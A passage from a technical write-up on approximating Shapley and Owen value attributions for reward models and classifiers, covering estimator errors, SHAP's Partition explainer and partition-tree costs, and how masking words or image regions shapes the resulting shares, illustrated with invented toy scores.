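LIME fits the same kind of sum with different weights. It gives more weight to masked inputs that are close to the original, and the user chooses how quickly the weight falls with distance. The result is generally not the Shapley value, and the shares need not add up to the total. If all eight versions of the guidebook answer count equally, plain regression gives −0.95, +0.25 and +1.35, which is close to the Shapley value. If the weights are concentrated on the full answer and the versions with one word missing, the regression gives the leave-one-out effects, −1.8, +0.2 and +0.8. Parcalabescu and Frank warn that LIME's results can vary greatly with this setting.

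### How many scores studies use, and how large the errors are

Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators on inputs small enough for an exact calculation. The table shows their results for a sentiment classifier with 14 tokens and an image classifier with 16 patches, at about 100 evaluations per unit. The errors are square roots of the reported mean squared errors, so they are on the scale of each classifier's output.

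| Estimator | Text, 1,440 evaluations | Image, 1,705 evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling of orders | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| SVARM | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| OddSHAP | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.006 | 0.003 |

SVARM, from *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023), averages the scores of sets that contain a unit separately from the scores of sets that don't. RegressionMSR fits decision trees to the sampled scores and corrects for the trees' errors. OddSHAP, Fumagalli and colleagues' own method, uses trees to find the important interactions and adds them to the regression. By the square-root law, sampling orders would need about eight times as many evaluations as Leverage SHAP to match it on the text. That is most of the 16,384 evaluations needed for an exact answer.

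Another method in the comparison treats all interactions among five or more units as zero. It did very well on most of the tree-based models, but on the text classifier its error was 0.04, worse than plain sampling of orders. So assuming that only small groups of words interact seems risky for a neural network, and probably for a reward model too.

A newer approach chooses each set based on the scores already seen. *ShaplEIG* (2026) uses a statistical model to predict which set would be most informative about the shares, and tests this method with up to 512 evaluations. However, the calculation between evaluations is slow. Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) report in *ShapleyOG* that it can take 23 hours to reach 2,048 evaluations, and that their own version is 233 to 1,634 times faster. Over 14 tasks, their version had the lowest pooled error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations,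 and it sometimes matched the best competitor's accuracy with only half as many evaluations. In total time, it is fastest when one evaluation takes a tenth of a second or more, but OddSHAP is faster when one takes a hundredth of a second. Their version is therefore better suited to a large, slow reward model than to one that returns 1,000 scores a second.

Applied work often uses far fewer evaluations. For image-text matching models, Parcalabescu and Frank sample 2p + 1 sets for p tokens and patches. For 32 units, that is 65 sets, or about two evaluations per unit, compared with 100 in the table. They then add up the absolute values of the shares, so the noise doesn't cancel out and even a patch with a true share of zero adds to the total.

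Goldshmidt starts by masking each object once, and cites earlier work in which this gave a 92 percent correlation with exact Shapley values. A high correlation still allows large errors in individual values. In the guidebook example, the leave-one-out effects have a correlation of 0.96 with the Shapley values, but the penalty they give "not" is nearly twice its Shapley value.

### Sampling error and masking error

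All the errors in the table are sampling errors, which are differences between the estimated and exact shares for the same value function. More computation reduces them, and scoring all 2^n sets removes them. A developer can check their size on a reward model without knowing the exact shares by repeating the estimate with new random sets and seeing how much the shares change.

Masking causes a separate error. If the reward model gives an off-distribution masked input a strange score, that score is part of v, and even an exact calculation will divide it among the words and image regions. Repeating the estimate with the same masking rule will not reveal the error, because every repetition contains it.

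Goldshmidt's experiments with vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, show how much the masking rule can matter. He changed how he covered the objects but kept the estimation method the same. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the object the question was about had the largest share in 58 percent of cases under one rule and 67 percent under another. The standard errors were below half a percentage point, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap.

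## Approximation over a tree of groups

The sampling methods draw from every possible order of adding the units. Another way to save computation is to group the units first, for example into phrases or image regions, and use only the orders that keep each group together. A unit's average contribution over these orders is its Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977. Koo et al. and Cao et al. both use Owen values to divide the scores of text reward models.

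### The Owen value

Suppose "very helpful" is a group in the guidebook answer "not very helpful", and "not" stands alone. Two of the six orders put "not" between "very" and "helpful", so they are excluded and four remain.

| Order of adding | not | very | helpful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not, very, helpful | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| not, helpful, very | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| very, helpful, not | −1.8 | +0.2 | +2.2 |
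| helpful, very, not | −1.8 | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| **Average** | **−1.00** | **+0.25** | **+1.35** |

The Shapley values were −0.97, +0.23 and +1.33, so here the two attributions are close but not equal.

In general, suppose there are m groups and unit i's group has t members. The Owen value of unit i is

Ω_i = Σ_H Σ_S [ |H|! (m − |H| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |S|! (t − |S| − 1)! / t! ] × [ v(Q_H ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q_H ∪ S) ]

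Here H runs over all sets of other groups, Q_H contains every unit in those groups, and S runs over all sets of i's fellow members. The formula applies the Shapley weights twice, once to the groups and once to the members of i's own group. It has fewer terms than the Shapley value because each of the other groups is either completely present or completely absent. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six units in groups of two, three and one. For a unit in the group of two, the Owen value averages eight changes in the score, while the Shapley value averages 32.

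Grouping also removes the mismatch between a phrase's share and the sum of its words' Shapley values. If the phrase is one of the groups, the Owen values of its words sum to the share it would get as a single unit. In the table, "very" and "helpful" sum to 1.60, which is also what "very helpful" gets in a game with only two players. The SHAP documentation lists this property as an advantage for strongly correlated features. The phrase's total does not depend on how the model scores texts that contain only half of it. This is useful for a reward model, because a text with half a phrase missing is probably further from its training data than a text with the whole phrase missing. Dividing the 1.60 between the two words still relies on scores for texts that contain only one of them.

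### The Partition explainer step by step

SHAP's Partition explainer extends the idea from one layer of groups to a partition tree, which splits the input into two groups, then each group in two, and so on down to single units. According to the documentation, the explainer computes Owen values recursively through this tree. An older copy of the source file, *_partition.py*, shows the individual steps.

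The user supplies a binary tree or uses the one that comes with SHAP's masking function for text or images. For the guidebook answer, the tree could first separate "not" from "very helpful" and then split "very helpful" into its two words.

The explainer scores the empty input at −1.0 and the full input at −0.4, so it has a difference of 0.6 to divide.

**Opening a group.** To divide the 0.6 between the two halves of the tree, the explainer needs a score for each half alone. "Not" scores −1.2, and "very helpful" scores 1.4. Together with the first two scores, these give the effect of adding each half with and without the other half present.

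| Half added | Other half | Change in score | Change × weight of ½ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| very helpful | absent | +2.4 | +1.2 |
| not | present | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| very helpful | present | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| not | absent | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The share of "not" is −0.9 − 0.1 = −1.0, and the group "very helpful" gets 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6.

The explainer puts the four rows in a queue and always takes next the row with the largest absolute weighted change. Here that is "very helpful" without "not". Opening this group without "not" requires scoring "very" and "helpful". The explainer later opens the same group with "not" present, which requires scoring "not very" and "not helpful". The weights halve at each level of the tree because each row splits into a version with the sibling group and a version without it. The main text of *ShapBPT* ranks groups in the queue by their total share, but its pseudocode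 ranks them by weight alone. The source code multiplies the weight by the absolute change, so it opens groups that lower the score as readily as groups that raise it.

The procedure stops when it reaches its scoring budget. The default limit in this copy of the code is 500 scores, including the two at the start, which leaves enough for 249 openings. Any group still in the queue keeps its share undivided.

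The explainer divides an unopened group's share among the group's members. Rashid and colleagues' version of the algorithm, which they call conceptually equivalent to SHAP's, splits the share equally. The next table shows what the guidebook answer would get with different budgets.

| Scores used | not | very | helpful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 4 | −1.00 | +0.80 | +0.80 |
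| 6 | −1.00 | +0.40 | +1.20 |
| 8 | −1.00 | +0.25 | +1.35 |

Every row adds up to 0.6, so the total doesn't show whether the explainer has finished. With four scores, "very" appears to matter as much as "helpful" only because the explainer did not separate them.

SHAP also has a faster setting, fixed_context, that measures each half in only one context. If the other half is always present, for instance, SHAP opens each group once and spreads the unexplained remainder over the group's members. This takes only 2n scores for n units, but the guidebook answer would get attributions of −1.27, +0.63 and +1.23. The source code contains a disabled line that would have made this setting the automatic choice for text, but the code below it uses both contexts.

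### How many scores a tree needs

With a budget of eight, the explainer used all eight sets of the three words, as an exact Shapley calculation does, so the tree saved no computation. To see when a tree does save computation, we can count the scores needed to open a group j splits below the top. Each of those j splits produced a sibling group that can be present or absent, so the group has 2^j contexts. Opening it takes two scores per context, or 2^(j+1) in all.

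In a balanced tree, there are 2^j groups at level j, so the whole level costs 2 × 4^j scores. Adding up the levels of a tree with n = 2^d units gives

2 × (1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^(d−1)) = (2/3)(4^d − 1) = (2/3)(n² − 1)

plus the two scores at the start. Rashid and colleagues use the same recurrence. Their closed formula has an exponent of d − 1 where the recurrence gives d, but this doesn't affect the conclusion that the cost grows as 4^d, or n².

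If every split separates one unit from all the rest, the tree has only one group to open at each level, but n − 1 levels. Opening these groups takes 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 2 scores. Adding the two scores at the start gives 2^n, the same number needed to compute the Shapley value.

| Units | Scores, balanced tree | Scores, one unit split off at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 44 | 256 |
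| 16 | 172 | 65,536 |
| 32 | 684 | about 4.3 billion |
| 256 | 43,692 | about 10^77 |

At 1,000 scores a second, a balanced tree over 256 tokens takes 44 seconds. A tree that splits off one token at a time would take 50 days for only 32 tokens. SHAP's documentation therefore states a quadratic running time only for balanced trees, and a comment in the source code repeats the condition. Koo et al. and Cao et al. both state the quadratic running time without this condition.

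Even if the number of scores grows only quadratically, single pixels require too many. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, and a balanced tree would need about 1.7 billion scores. In practice, the budget limits how far down the tree the explainer gets, so the depth of the important regions matters. Isolating one region d splits below the top requires opening d nested groups, which takes 2(2^d − 1) scores. This comes to 30 scores for a region four splits down and 510 for a region eight splits down, which is more than the default budget.

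### Whether Owen values equal Shapley values

Owen values can differ from Shapley values, although Koo and colleagues write that the two "provably produce the same solution". The guidebook answer is a counterexample, and so is the toy example in the same appendix. In the toy example, a reward model scores "I like apples" and its masked versions, and the Shapley values are 0.32 for "I", 0.62 for "like" and 1.17 for "apples". If "like apples" is a group, the Owen values calculated from the same scores are 0.35, 0.60 and 1.15.

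For their claim, Koo and colleagues cite López and Saboya (2009), in *On the relationship between Shapley and Owen values*, who derive a weaker result. They obtain the Shapley value as an average of Owen values over all groupings of the same kind, meaning groupings with the same number of groups and the same group sizes. Three words allow three groupings into a pair and a single word:

| Pair | not | very | helpful |
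| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| very, helpful | −1.00 | +0.25 | +1.35 |
| not, very | −0.95 | +0.25 | +1.30 |
| not, helpful | −0.95 | +0.20 | +1.35 |
| **Average** | **−0.97** | **+0.23** | **+1.33** |

The average of the three rows equals the Shapley value, though no single row does. *The Shapley Value, the Owen Value, and the Veil of Ignorance* (2009) states more generally that the Shapley value is the expected Owen value when the grouping is chosen at random by a rule that treats all units alike. Averaging over every grouping quickly becomes impractical. There are about 489 million ways to divide twenty words into four groups of five, and nearly all of them split up the phrases that motivated the grouping.

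A single tree gives the Shapley value only if the scores have a suitable structure. SHAP's documentation mentions linear models, in which units don't interact, but Owen values on any binary tree also equal Shapley values when no interaction involves more than two units. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the units involved, whereas a binary tree halves it at every split that separates some of those units from the others. Only one split separates a pair, so each unit gets half, as in the Shapley value.

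In the guidebook example, the gap between the tree's values and the Shapley values comes entirely from the three-word interaction of −0.2. The Shapley value splits this interaction equally, giving each word about −0.067, while the tree gives half, −0.1, to "not" and −0.05 each to "very" and "helpful". The gap is small because the interaction is small. We can't assume the same for reward models in general, since the text classifier tested by Fumagalli and colleagues seemed to have large interactions among five or more units.

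Suppose a reward model adds 1.6 points for an exact eight-word quotation and nothing if any word is missing. The Shapley value and a balanced tree both give each word 0.2. A tree that splits off one word at a time gives the first word 0.8, the second 0.4, the third 0.2, and the last two 0.0125 each. All eight words affect the score equally, so their shares differ only because of their places in the tree.

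### Trees for images

SHAP's standard tree for images cuts the picture in half along its longer side, then cuts each half the same way, down to single pixels. The tree is easy to compute and nearly balanced, but its cuts ignore what is in the picture. A rectangle might contain half a wheel and some pavement, and the explainer then has to open many more groups to separate them.

LIME usually starts by segmenting an image into regions of similar appearance. These regions follow edges, but they stay fixed. If the segmentation puts a wheel and the pavement in one region, LIME cannot separate them.

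ShapBPT, the method of Rashid and colleagues, combines regions that follow edges with a tree that the explainer can open further. It builds the tree from the bottom up. Each pixel starts as its own region, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two neighboring regions with the smallest distance until one region covers the picture. The distance is

(sum of squared color ranges) × area × √perimeter

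with all three quantities measured on the merged region. The color term delays merges between regions of different colors, and the perimeter term delays merges that create ragged shapes. The area term keeps large regions from absorbing everything around them one pixel at a time, which would produce the expensive kind of tree described above. The result is only roughly balanced. ShapBPT then divides the model's output over this tree in the same way as the Partition explainer.

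Rashid and colleagues tested the distance on 100 photographs with a budget of 100 scores. The best overlap between the highlighted region and the object's true outline fell by 3.8 percent without the perimeter term and by 24.4 percent without the color term. They kept the area term because the trees became unbalanced without it.

The main experiments compare the two kinds of tree at budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 scores, along with LIME and several gradient-based methods. The models tested are image classifiers, an object detector, a facial attribute recognizer and an anomaly detector, but no reward models. Two of the metrics depend only on the model's output. One measures how quickly the output recovers as pixels are revealed, starting with the highest-ranked, and the other measures how quickly it falls as pixels are removed in the same order. The remaining two measure overlap with an outline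 of the object, one at the best cutoff and the other averaged over all cutoffs.

Averaged over the experiments, the image-adaptive tree did better than the axis-aligned tree on all four metrics, and with only 100 scores it beat most of the other methods. Single experiments were more mixed. On 574 photographs and a ResNet-50 classifier, the axis-aligned tree was slightly better at recovering the output, while the image-adaptive tree was better on pixel removal and overlap. A tree that follows color edges has an advantage on the overlap metrics, since object outlines usually follow those edges too. These metrics are also fair only if the classifier used the whole object and nothing else, and Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may rely on part of the object or on a weak correlation.

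One experiment avoids this problem. It replaces the classifier with an artificial model whose output is the fraction of the object's pixels that remain visible, so the correct attribution is known exactly. This model is linear, and for linear models every tree gives the same Owen values once all its groups have been opened, so any difference between the trees must come from groups that the explainer had not opened when the budget ran out. The image-adaptive tree scored better at every budget in the main comparison. In a further test with budgets from 100 to 2,000 in steps of 100, the axis-aligned tree needed a much larger budget to reach similar results. This is good evidence that following the edges in an image saves computation when the important region is a single object with a visible outline.

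Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students with a background in machine learning to rank four explanations for each of four pictures, from most to least helpful. One of the four methods was Grad-CAM, which makes a heat map from a network's gradients.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Axis-aligned tree | 6% | 3.24 |

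The students clearly preferred ShapBPT to the axis-aligned tree (p = 0.00008). They also ranked it above Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092), but those differences are not significant at the usual 0.05 level, and all 80 rankings concern the same four pictures. In follow-up discussions, the students said they liked the crisp maps with little noise. A map can be crisp and have little noise but still be wrong about the model, so the study is better evidence of readability than of accuracy.

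For pictures, a tree of objects and their parts might work better than one based on color. Segment Anything, a widely used segmentation model, finds objects well, but its regions overlap and don't form a hierarchy, so they can't directly serve as a partition tree. Rashid and colleagues suggest painting the regions onto the picture from largest to smallest to remove the overlaps, then merging neighbors into a tree. They leave this to future work.

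### Trees for text

Phrases, sentences and paragraphs are obvious groups in a text. In SCAR, Cao and colleagues use tokens as the units for very short responses, phrases for medium-length ones, and sentences for long ones. The phrases come from a constituency parser, which divides a sentence into nested grammatical parts such as noun phrases and verb phrases. They then build a tree from the units with a heuristic parsing algorithm and compute Owen values over it with the SHAP package. Larger units reduce the amount of computation whatever the shape of the tree, and in their summarization task phrases gave a higher reward per hour of computation than tokens did.

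Grammatical trees in English are often far from balanced, because a phrase tends to begin with a short word and continue with a long remainder. "You should boil it for eight minutes" splits into "you" and the rest, and then into "should" and the rest. The remaining five words split into "boil it" and "for eight minutes". Going down to single words takes 80 scores with this tree and 36 with a balanced one, while the exact Shapley value takes 128. The difference between the two trees can be much larger for longer sentences. A tree that splits off one word at a time exceeds the default budget of 500 at nine words.

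A developer could balance the tree by cutting long sentences near the middle, but some cuts would break up phrases. Skipping the tree may be better for short answers, since exact Shapley values for ten words take only about a second to compute and don't depend on how the words are grouped.

The explainer also requires exactly two branches at every split. Suppose an answer gives the right boiling time in three sentences, and the score rises by 3 points if at least one of them is present. The Shapley value gives each sentence 1 point. A binary tree has to pair two of the sentences, so it gives 0.75 points to each of these and 1.5 to the third. Rashid and colleagues derive a version of the formula that allows any number of branches, which would treat the three sentences equally. A proposal on GitHub would add user-defined groups to SHAP, including Winter values, which extend the Owen value to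 several levels of groups.

### What wrong groups and small budgets do to the map

If the budget runs out before the explainer has opened a group, every unit in it gets the same share, which produces flat blocks on a picture. The explainer goes deeper where the score changes most, so a map can show fine detail in one corner and coarse blocks elsewhere. A reader could easily mistake a coarse block for a large region that the reward model treats as uniform. If the explainer instead opened the axis-aligned tree level by level, a budget of 500 scores would be enough to divide a 224 by 224 picture into 16 squares of 56 by 56 pixels, but not to finish cutting these in half. Text is also approximated this way, since a balanced tree over 256 tokens requires 21,845 openings and the default budget allows 249.

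Equal sharing causes the largest errors when a group straddles a boundary. Suppose a rectangle contains part of a sharp face, worth +2 points, and an equally large piece of background that has no effect. Until the explainer splits the rectangle, the background gets 1 of the 2 points. An image-adaptive tree makes this less likely if the face and background differ in color, but it can still group part of a pale face with the pale wall behind it.

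Some groups may never be opened because the effects of their parts cancel. Suppose a sentence contains a correct instruction that raises the score by 1.5 points and an insult that lowers it by 1.5. Adding the whole sentence leaves the score unchanged, so the sentence is placed last in the queue. If the budget runs out before it is opened, all its words get a share of zero, and someone using the attributions to find out what lowers the reward model's score would miss the insult.

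A larger budget solves these problems but doesn't remove the tree's influence on large interactions. This influence may be especially strong for image reward models if a gray patch anywhere in a picture greatly lowers the score. As an extreme case, suppose an intact picture of a red bicycle against a wall scores 2 points more than any version with a patch removed. The Shapley value would spread the 2 points evenly over all the pixels. If the image-adaptive tree first separates the bicycle from the wall, each gets 1 point. A bicycle that covers a tenth of the picture would then get nine times as much credit per pixel as the wall, although the model responds in the same way to damage in either. The map would also do well on the overlap metrics, because it highlights the object.

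A developer can check the approximation in two ways without knowing the correct shares. The source code returns the values left on unopened groups separately from the final shares, which shows how much of the score the explainer spread across units without opening their groups. This check misses groups whose effects cancel, because their value is zero. The developer can also run the explainer to the end with two different trees over the same units. If the shares differ, the score contains interactions among three or more units.

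## How words are removed

In the guidebook example, removing a word has so far meant deleting it. Other masking rules replace the word with something else, and each rule gives the reward model a different text. The table shows what the model receives when a method removes "not" from "not very helpful".

| Masking rule | What the network receives | Same length? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | "very helpful" | no |
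| Blank space | a gap, then "very helpful" | depends on the tokenizer |
| Mask token | a symbol for a hidden word, then "very helpful" | yes |
| Padding or null vector | a vector with little meaning, then "very helpful" | yes |
| Sampled words | "really very helpful", "not very helpful" and so on | roughly |

Deleting words is an edit a writer could make, so it suits someone who wants to know whether an answer would score higher without a certain phrase. In SCAR, Cao and colleagues define v(S) by deletion, although in practice they fill the gaps with blank spaces. Spaces can keep the remaining words near their original positions, but some tokenizers merge a run of spaces into one token, so the tokenized text may still get shorter.

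In a toy example by Koo and colleagues, a mask token replaces "like" in "I like apples". The token marks the missing word, so the network could in principle distinguish a gap from a shorter sentence. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) recommends mask tokens for language models because a vector of zeros or averages is unlike normal input and may add artificial information. But a mask token is familiar only to a network trained with it. BERT is an encoder trained with mask tokens to predict hidden words. Many reward models start from left-to-right language models, which are normally trained without mask tokens.

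To remove a word, Enouen and colleagues replace it with the padding token, a filler that evens out the lengths of texts processed together. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, also use padding, swapping in its embedding, the vector that represents a token inside the network. They argue that padding is a real token in the network's vocabulary but almost never occurs inside a response, so it carries little content there.

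### Fixed and sampled replacements

All of these rules except the last use a fixed replacement. Let x be the prompt, y_S the kept units of the answer, and b the filler for every gap. With a reward model r, the value function is

v(S) = r(x, y_S with b in the gaps)

For deletion, b is nothing at all. A sampled replacement fills the gaps with words z drawn from a distribution q and averages the scores:

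v(S) = E_{z∼q} [ r(x, y_S with z in the gaps) ] ≈ (1/k) Σ_j r(x, y_S with z_j in the gaps)

where z_1 to z_k are separate draws. The draws can ignore the kept words, for instance by coming from other answers in the training data. Alternatively, a language model can choose words that fit the kept ones, so that q becomes q(z | x, y_S).

Replacing a word with a fixed filler measures how the score responds to that particular substitution. Using random words instead measures how the actual word compares with an arbitrary one. Using words that fit the kept ones measures the score to expect when only the kept words are known. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) describes the choice as between explaining the model, by breaking the correlations between words, and explaining the data, by preserving them.

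Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to an answer that signs off with "regards", gives 0 to other sign-offs, and ignores the word "kind". The answer ends with "kind regards". If random fills produce "regards" half the time, "regards" gets a share of +0.5 and "kind" gets 0. Suppose instead that a language model fills the gaps, always following "kind" with "regards" but otherwise writing "regards" half the time. The average score is 0.5 when neither word is kept and 1 in the other three cases, so each word gets +0.25. "Kind" gets a positive share because it predicts "regards", even though the reward model ignores it. Fixed or random replacements are therefore better for a developer who wants to know what a generator could exploit.

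Fitted words give the reward model complete, fluent answers to score, which are closer to what annotators compared. The ideal version of Cao and colleagues' method samples the missing units from the generator under training. But a left-to-right generator chooses each word based on the words before it, so it can't directly fill a gap to fit the words that follow. BERT can use the words on both sides of a gap. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) cites work from 2020 that draws replacements from BERT to measure leave-one-out effects.

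Sampling also takes more computation. With 50 draws for each incomplete version, the guidebook answer would need 351 scores instead of 8. Methods that already sample orders can avoid most of the extra scoring. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) draws one new fill for each random order, so averaging over the orders also averages over the fills.

### The guidebook answer under three rules

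The next table gives invented scores for the guidebook answer under three rules. The deletion scores are the same as before. For the last column, a language model fills the gaps with words that fit the question and the remaining words.

| Words kept | Deletion | Mask tokens | Sampled words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | −1.0 | −1.8 | 0.9 |
| not | −1.2 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| very | −0.8 | −1.5 | 0.8 |
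| helpful | 0.8 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| not very | −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| not helpful | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| very helpful | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| not very helpful | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Dividing each column with the exact Shapley formula gives these shares:

| Word | Deletion | Mask tokens | Sampled words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not | −0.97 | −0.17 | −1.40 |
| very | +0.23 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| helpful | +1.33 | +1.28 | +0.10 |
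| **Total** | **0.60** | **1.40** | **−1.30** |

Deleting "not" turns a criticism into praise, and the score rises to 1.4. Replacing it with a mask token leaves the hidden word unknown, so in this example the score rises only to 0.3, and the penalty for "not" nearly disappears. If sampled words replace the removed ones, the starting point is an average answer to the question, which scores 0.9. Most answers are favorable, so "helpful" adds little, and "not" accounts for slightly more than the 1.3-point shortfall from that average.

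The word "not" lowers the score most under all three rules, but the measured size of its effect differs greatly between them. "Helpful" is decisive in raising the score under two rules and almost irrelevant under the third.

### The end marker and the chat template

If an attribution method treats the end marker as a unit and deletes it, the reward model's final layer reads the score at an ordinary word, where the network was never trained to produce one.

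Removing the marker as if it were another word can distort the shares of all the other words. Suppose the model always returns the same score when the marker is missing. A word then affects the score only when the marker is present, so its whole effect is an interaction with the marker, and the two split it equally. If the words don't otherwise interact, the marker gets half of the total, and each word's share is half of what it would be with the marker held fixed.

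Koo and colleagues show an example in which almost all their methods for spreading a reward over an answer still place importance on the terminating token. They suspect this is because the reward model learned its scores at that token.

Chat templates, the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, raise a similar problem because a reward model may depend on them to tell the question from the answer. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) found that when a language model answered short questions, template tokens received 36 percent of the attribution by absolute size and the question received 25 percent. Much of the template's share was on the token that opens every text. Nguyen used a gradient method with an all-zero filler, so the percentages may not carry over to Shapley values of a reward score. Still, they suggest keeping the template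 and end marker in place, and not treating them as units, when the aim is to divide the score among an answer's words.

If the scoring software finds the end of an answer by looking for the first padding token, replacing words in the middle with padding makes it read the score just before the gap. In a left-to-right model, nothing after that point can then affect the score. A developer can check for this by changing a word after the gap and seeing whether the score changes.

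### Length, grammar and negation

Deleting words shortens the answer, which matters if the reward model favors long answers. Length bias is a known concern in automatic judging. Cao and colleagues, for instance, evaluate their trained chatbot with AlpacaEval partly because it is designed to handle this bias.

If each extra token adds 0.02 points to a score regardless of its content, then by linearity the Shapley value under deletion includes 0.02 points for every token in a unit. A 30-token sentence therefore gets 0.6 points for its length alone. If the sentence's tokens are instead replaced with padding tokens that the network counts like any others, its length contributes nothing. Including the 0.6 points is correct for estimating how the answer would have scored without the sentence, but misleading for judging whether the model rewards the sentence's content.

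The difference between the shares computed under the two rules is a rough estimate of the length effect, but it also includes other effects, such as how padding changes the network's output.

Removing words can also break a sentence's grammar, which a reward model may penalize whatever the content. Suppose an answer has five words, and the model subtracts 1 point if any are missing, no matter how many. Avoiding the penalty requires all five words, so the Shapley value gives each one 0.2 points for completing the sentence, and a preposition gets as much of this credit as the main verb. Replacing missing words with mask tokens doesn't solve the problem if the model treats the tokens as errors too. Replacing them with sampled words can keep most versions grammatical. Using whole phrases or sentences as units reduces the number of broken versions, whichever removal method is used.

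Removing a negation can reverse a sentence's advice while leaving it grammatical. Deleting "not" from "Do not mix bleach and ammonia" produces a dangerous instruction, which a reward model trained for safety should score much lower. "Not" would then get a large positive share. That share correctly describes the effect of the deletion, but it depends on comparing a warning with its opposite. A language model asked to fill the same gap might often restore "not" or write "never", which would make the word appear less important. To measure how much the whole warning contributed, one should treat the entire sentence as one unit.

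### Evidence on the choice of filler

The experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closest to a direct test on reward models. They used a process reward model, which grades each step of a chain of reasoning, to train the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They defined a token's influence as the fall in the step's reward when a null vector replaces the token, and gave more influential tokens a larger reward or penalty. They then repeated the training with four different null vectors and measured average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

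| Null vector | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- |
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Average of the vocabulary's vectors | 52.5% |
| All zeros | 51.4% |
| End-of-turn token | 50.3% |
| None, same reward for every token in a step | 50.6% |

Dividing the reward among tokens raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when removed words were replaced with padding, but lowered it slightly when they were replaced with the end-of-turn token. Wu and colleagues explain that the end-of-turn token signals a finished response, which is closely tied to what the reward model scores, so inserting it adds evidence instead of removing a word. Padding is not entirely blank either, because the same token marks the boundary between documents in Qwen models.

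The results show that the filler matters for training, but they don't measure how much the attributions differ. Wu and colleagues estimated each token's influence from a gradient instead of actually replacing the token, and they note that this estimate may be less reliable for artificial vectors such as zeros. The table gives a single accuracy for each filler with no margin of error, so gaps of about a point could be noise.

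*DeltaTrace* (2026) uses an end-of-sequence vector to mask words in a language model's prompt. It attributes the log probability of a fixed response, rather than a grade for a finished answer, to those words. The end-of-sequence vector may therefore be less misleading there than with a reward model, although padding could still work better.

Sampled words aren't necessarily neutral either. In Lu's experiments, a BERT sentiment classifier labels the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative, and Lu's reference ranking lists "plot" as the second-strongest contributor to that label. Yet the classifier gives "plot is fun but brief" a 3 percent probability of being negative and "practice is fun but brief" a 51 percent probability. Restoring "plot" lowers the probability by 48 points because the sampled replacement, "practice", happened to raise it much more than "plot" does.

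Lu compared random words with words chosen by a language model as replacements for removed words, using five classification datasets. Lu tested each attribution by replacing the words it ranked highest or lowest with padding and measuring how much the classifier's output changed. Attributions from random words did better on two sentiment datasets and one inference dataset, which suggests that fluent replacements are not always best.

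Giving more weight to replacement words for which the classifier did not clearly favor any class improved both kinds of sampling on BERT. A reward model outputs a score, not class probabilities, so the nearest equivalent might be to prefer replacements whose own scores are close to the average answer's score, but that would need testing.

The data used to train the language model that fills in removed words also matters. *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* (2023) points out that random words and words from a general language model can both still produce texts unlike the classifier's training data. It therefore trains the language model on that data first. Lu also tried this and found a significant improvement over fills from a general language model. For a reward model, this would mean training the filling model on the prompts and answers that annotators compared.

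Another approach is to train the network on text with words removed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model trained to restore partly masked text, so a mask token is a familiar input that marks a position with no information. The token would also be familiar to a reward model built on such a network, but the model's scores for masked answers would still be extrapolations unless the reward training included masked answers too. Annotators' choices between complete answers don't provide a correct score for an answer with half its words hidden, so the developer would have to define one, for example as the average score of the answer's possible completions.

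## How image regions are removed

When an attribution method deletes a word, the rest of the sentence closes up around the gap. A picture can't close up in this way, so every removed region needs new pixels. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, write the masked picture as

x_S = m(S) ⊙ x + (1 − m(S)) ⊙ x₀

where x is the original picture, m(S) is 1 at every pixel of the kept regions and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and x₀ is the picture that supplies the fill. For flat colors and blur, x₀ is the same for every set S. For inpainting, which fills a gap to match its surroundings, x₀ depends on which regions remain.

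The table shows what happens when each kind of masking removes the bicycle from a picture of a red bicycle against a brick wall.

| Masking | What replaces the bicycle | What is left of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat gray or black | one color | its outline |
| Average color of the picture | one muted color | its outline |
| Average color of the bicycle | one dull red | its outline and color |
| Blur, small kernel | a soft-edged bicycle | nearly everything |
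| Blur, large kernel | a reddish smudge | its color and rough position |
| Classical inpainting | smeared wall colors | little, apart from stray edge pixels |
| Generative inpainting | new bricks, or a new bicycle | little, or a substitute |

### Flat colors and averages

A flat color is the simplest fill, but it creates hard edges, and a gray patch in the shape of a bicycle is still recognizable as a bicycle.

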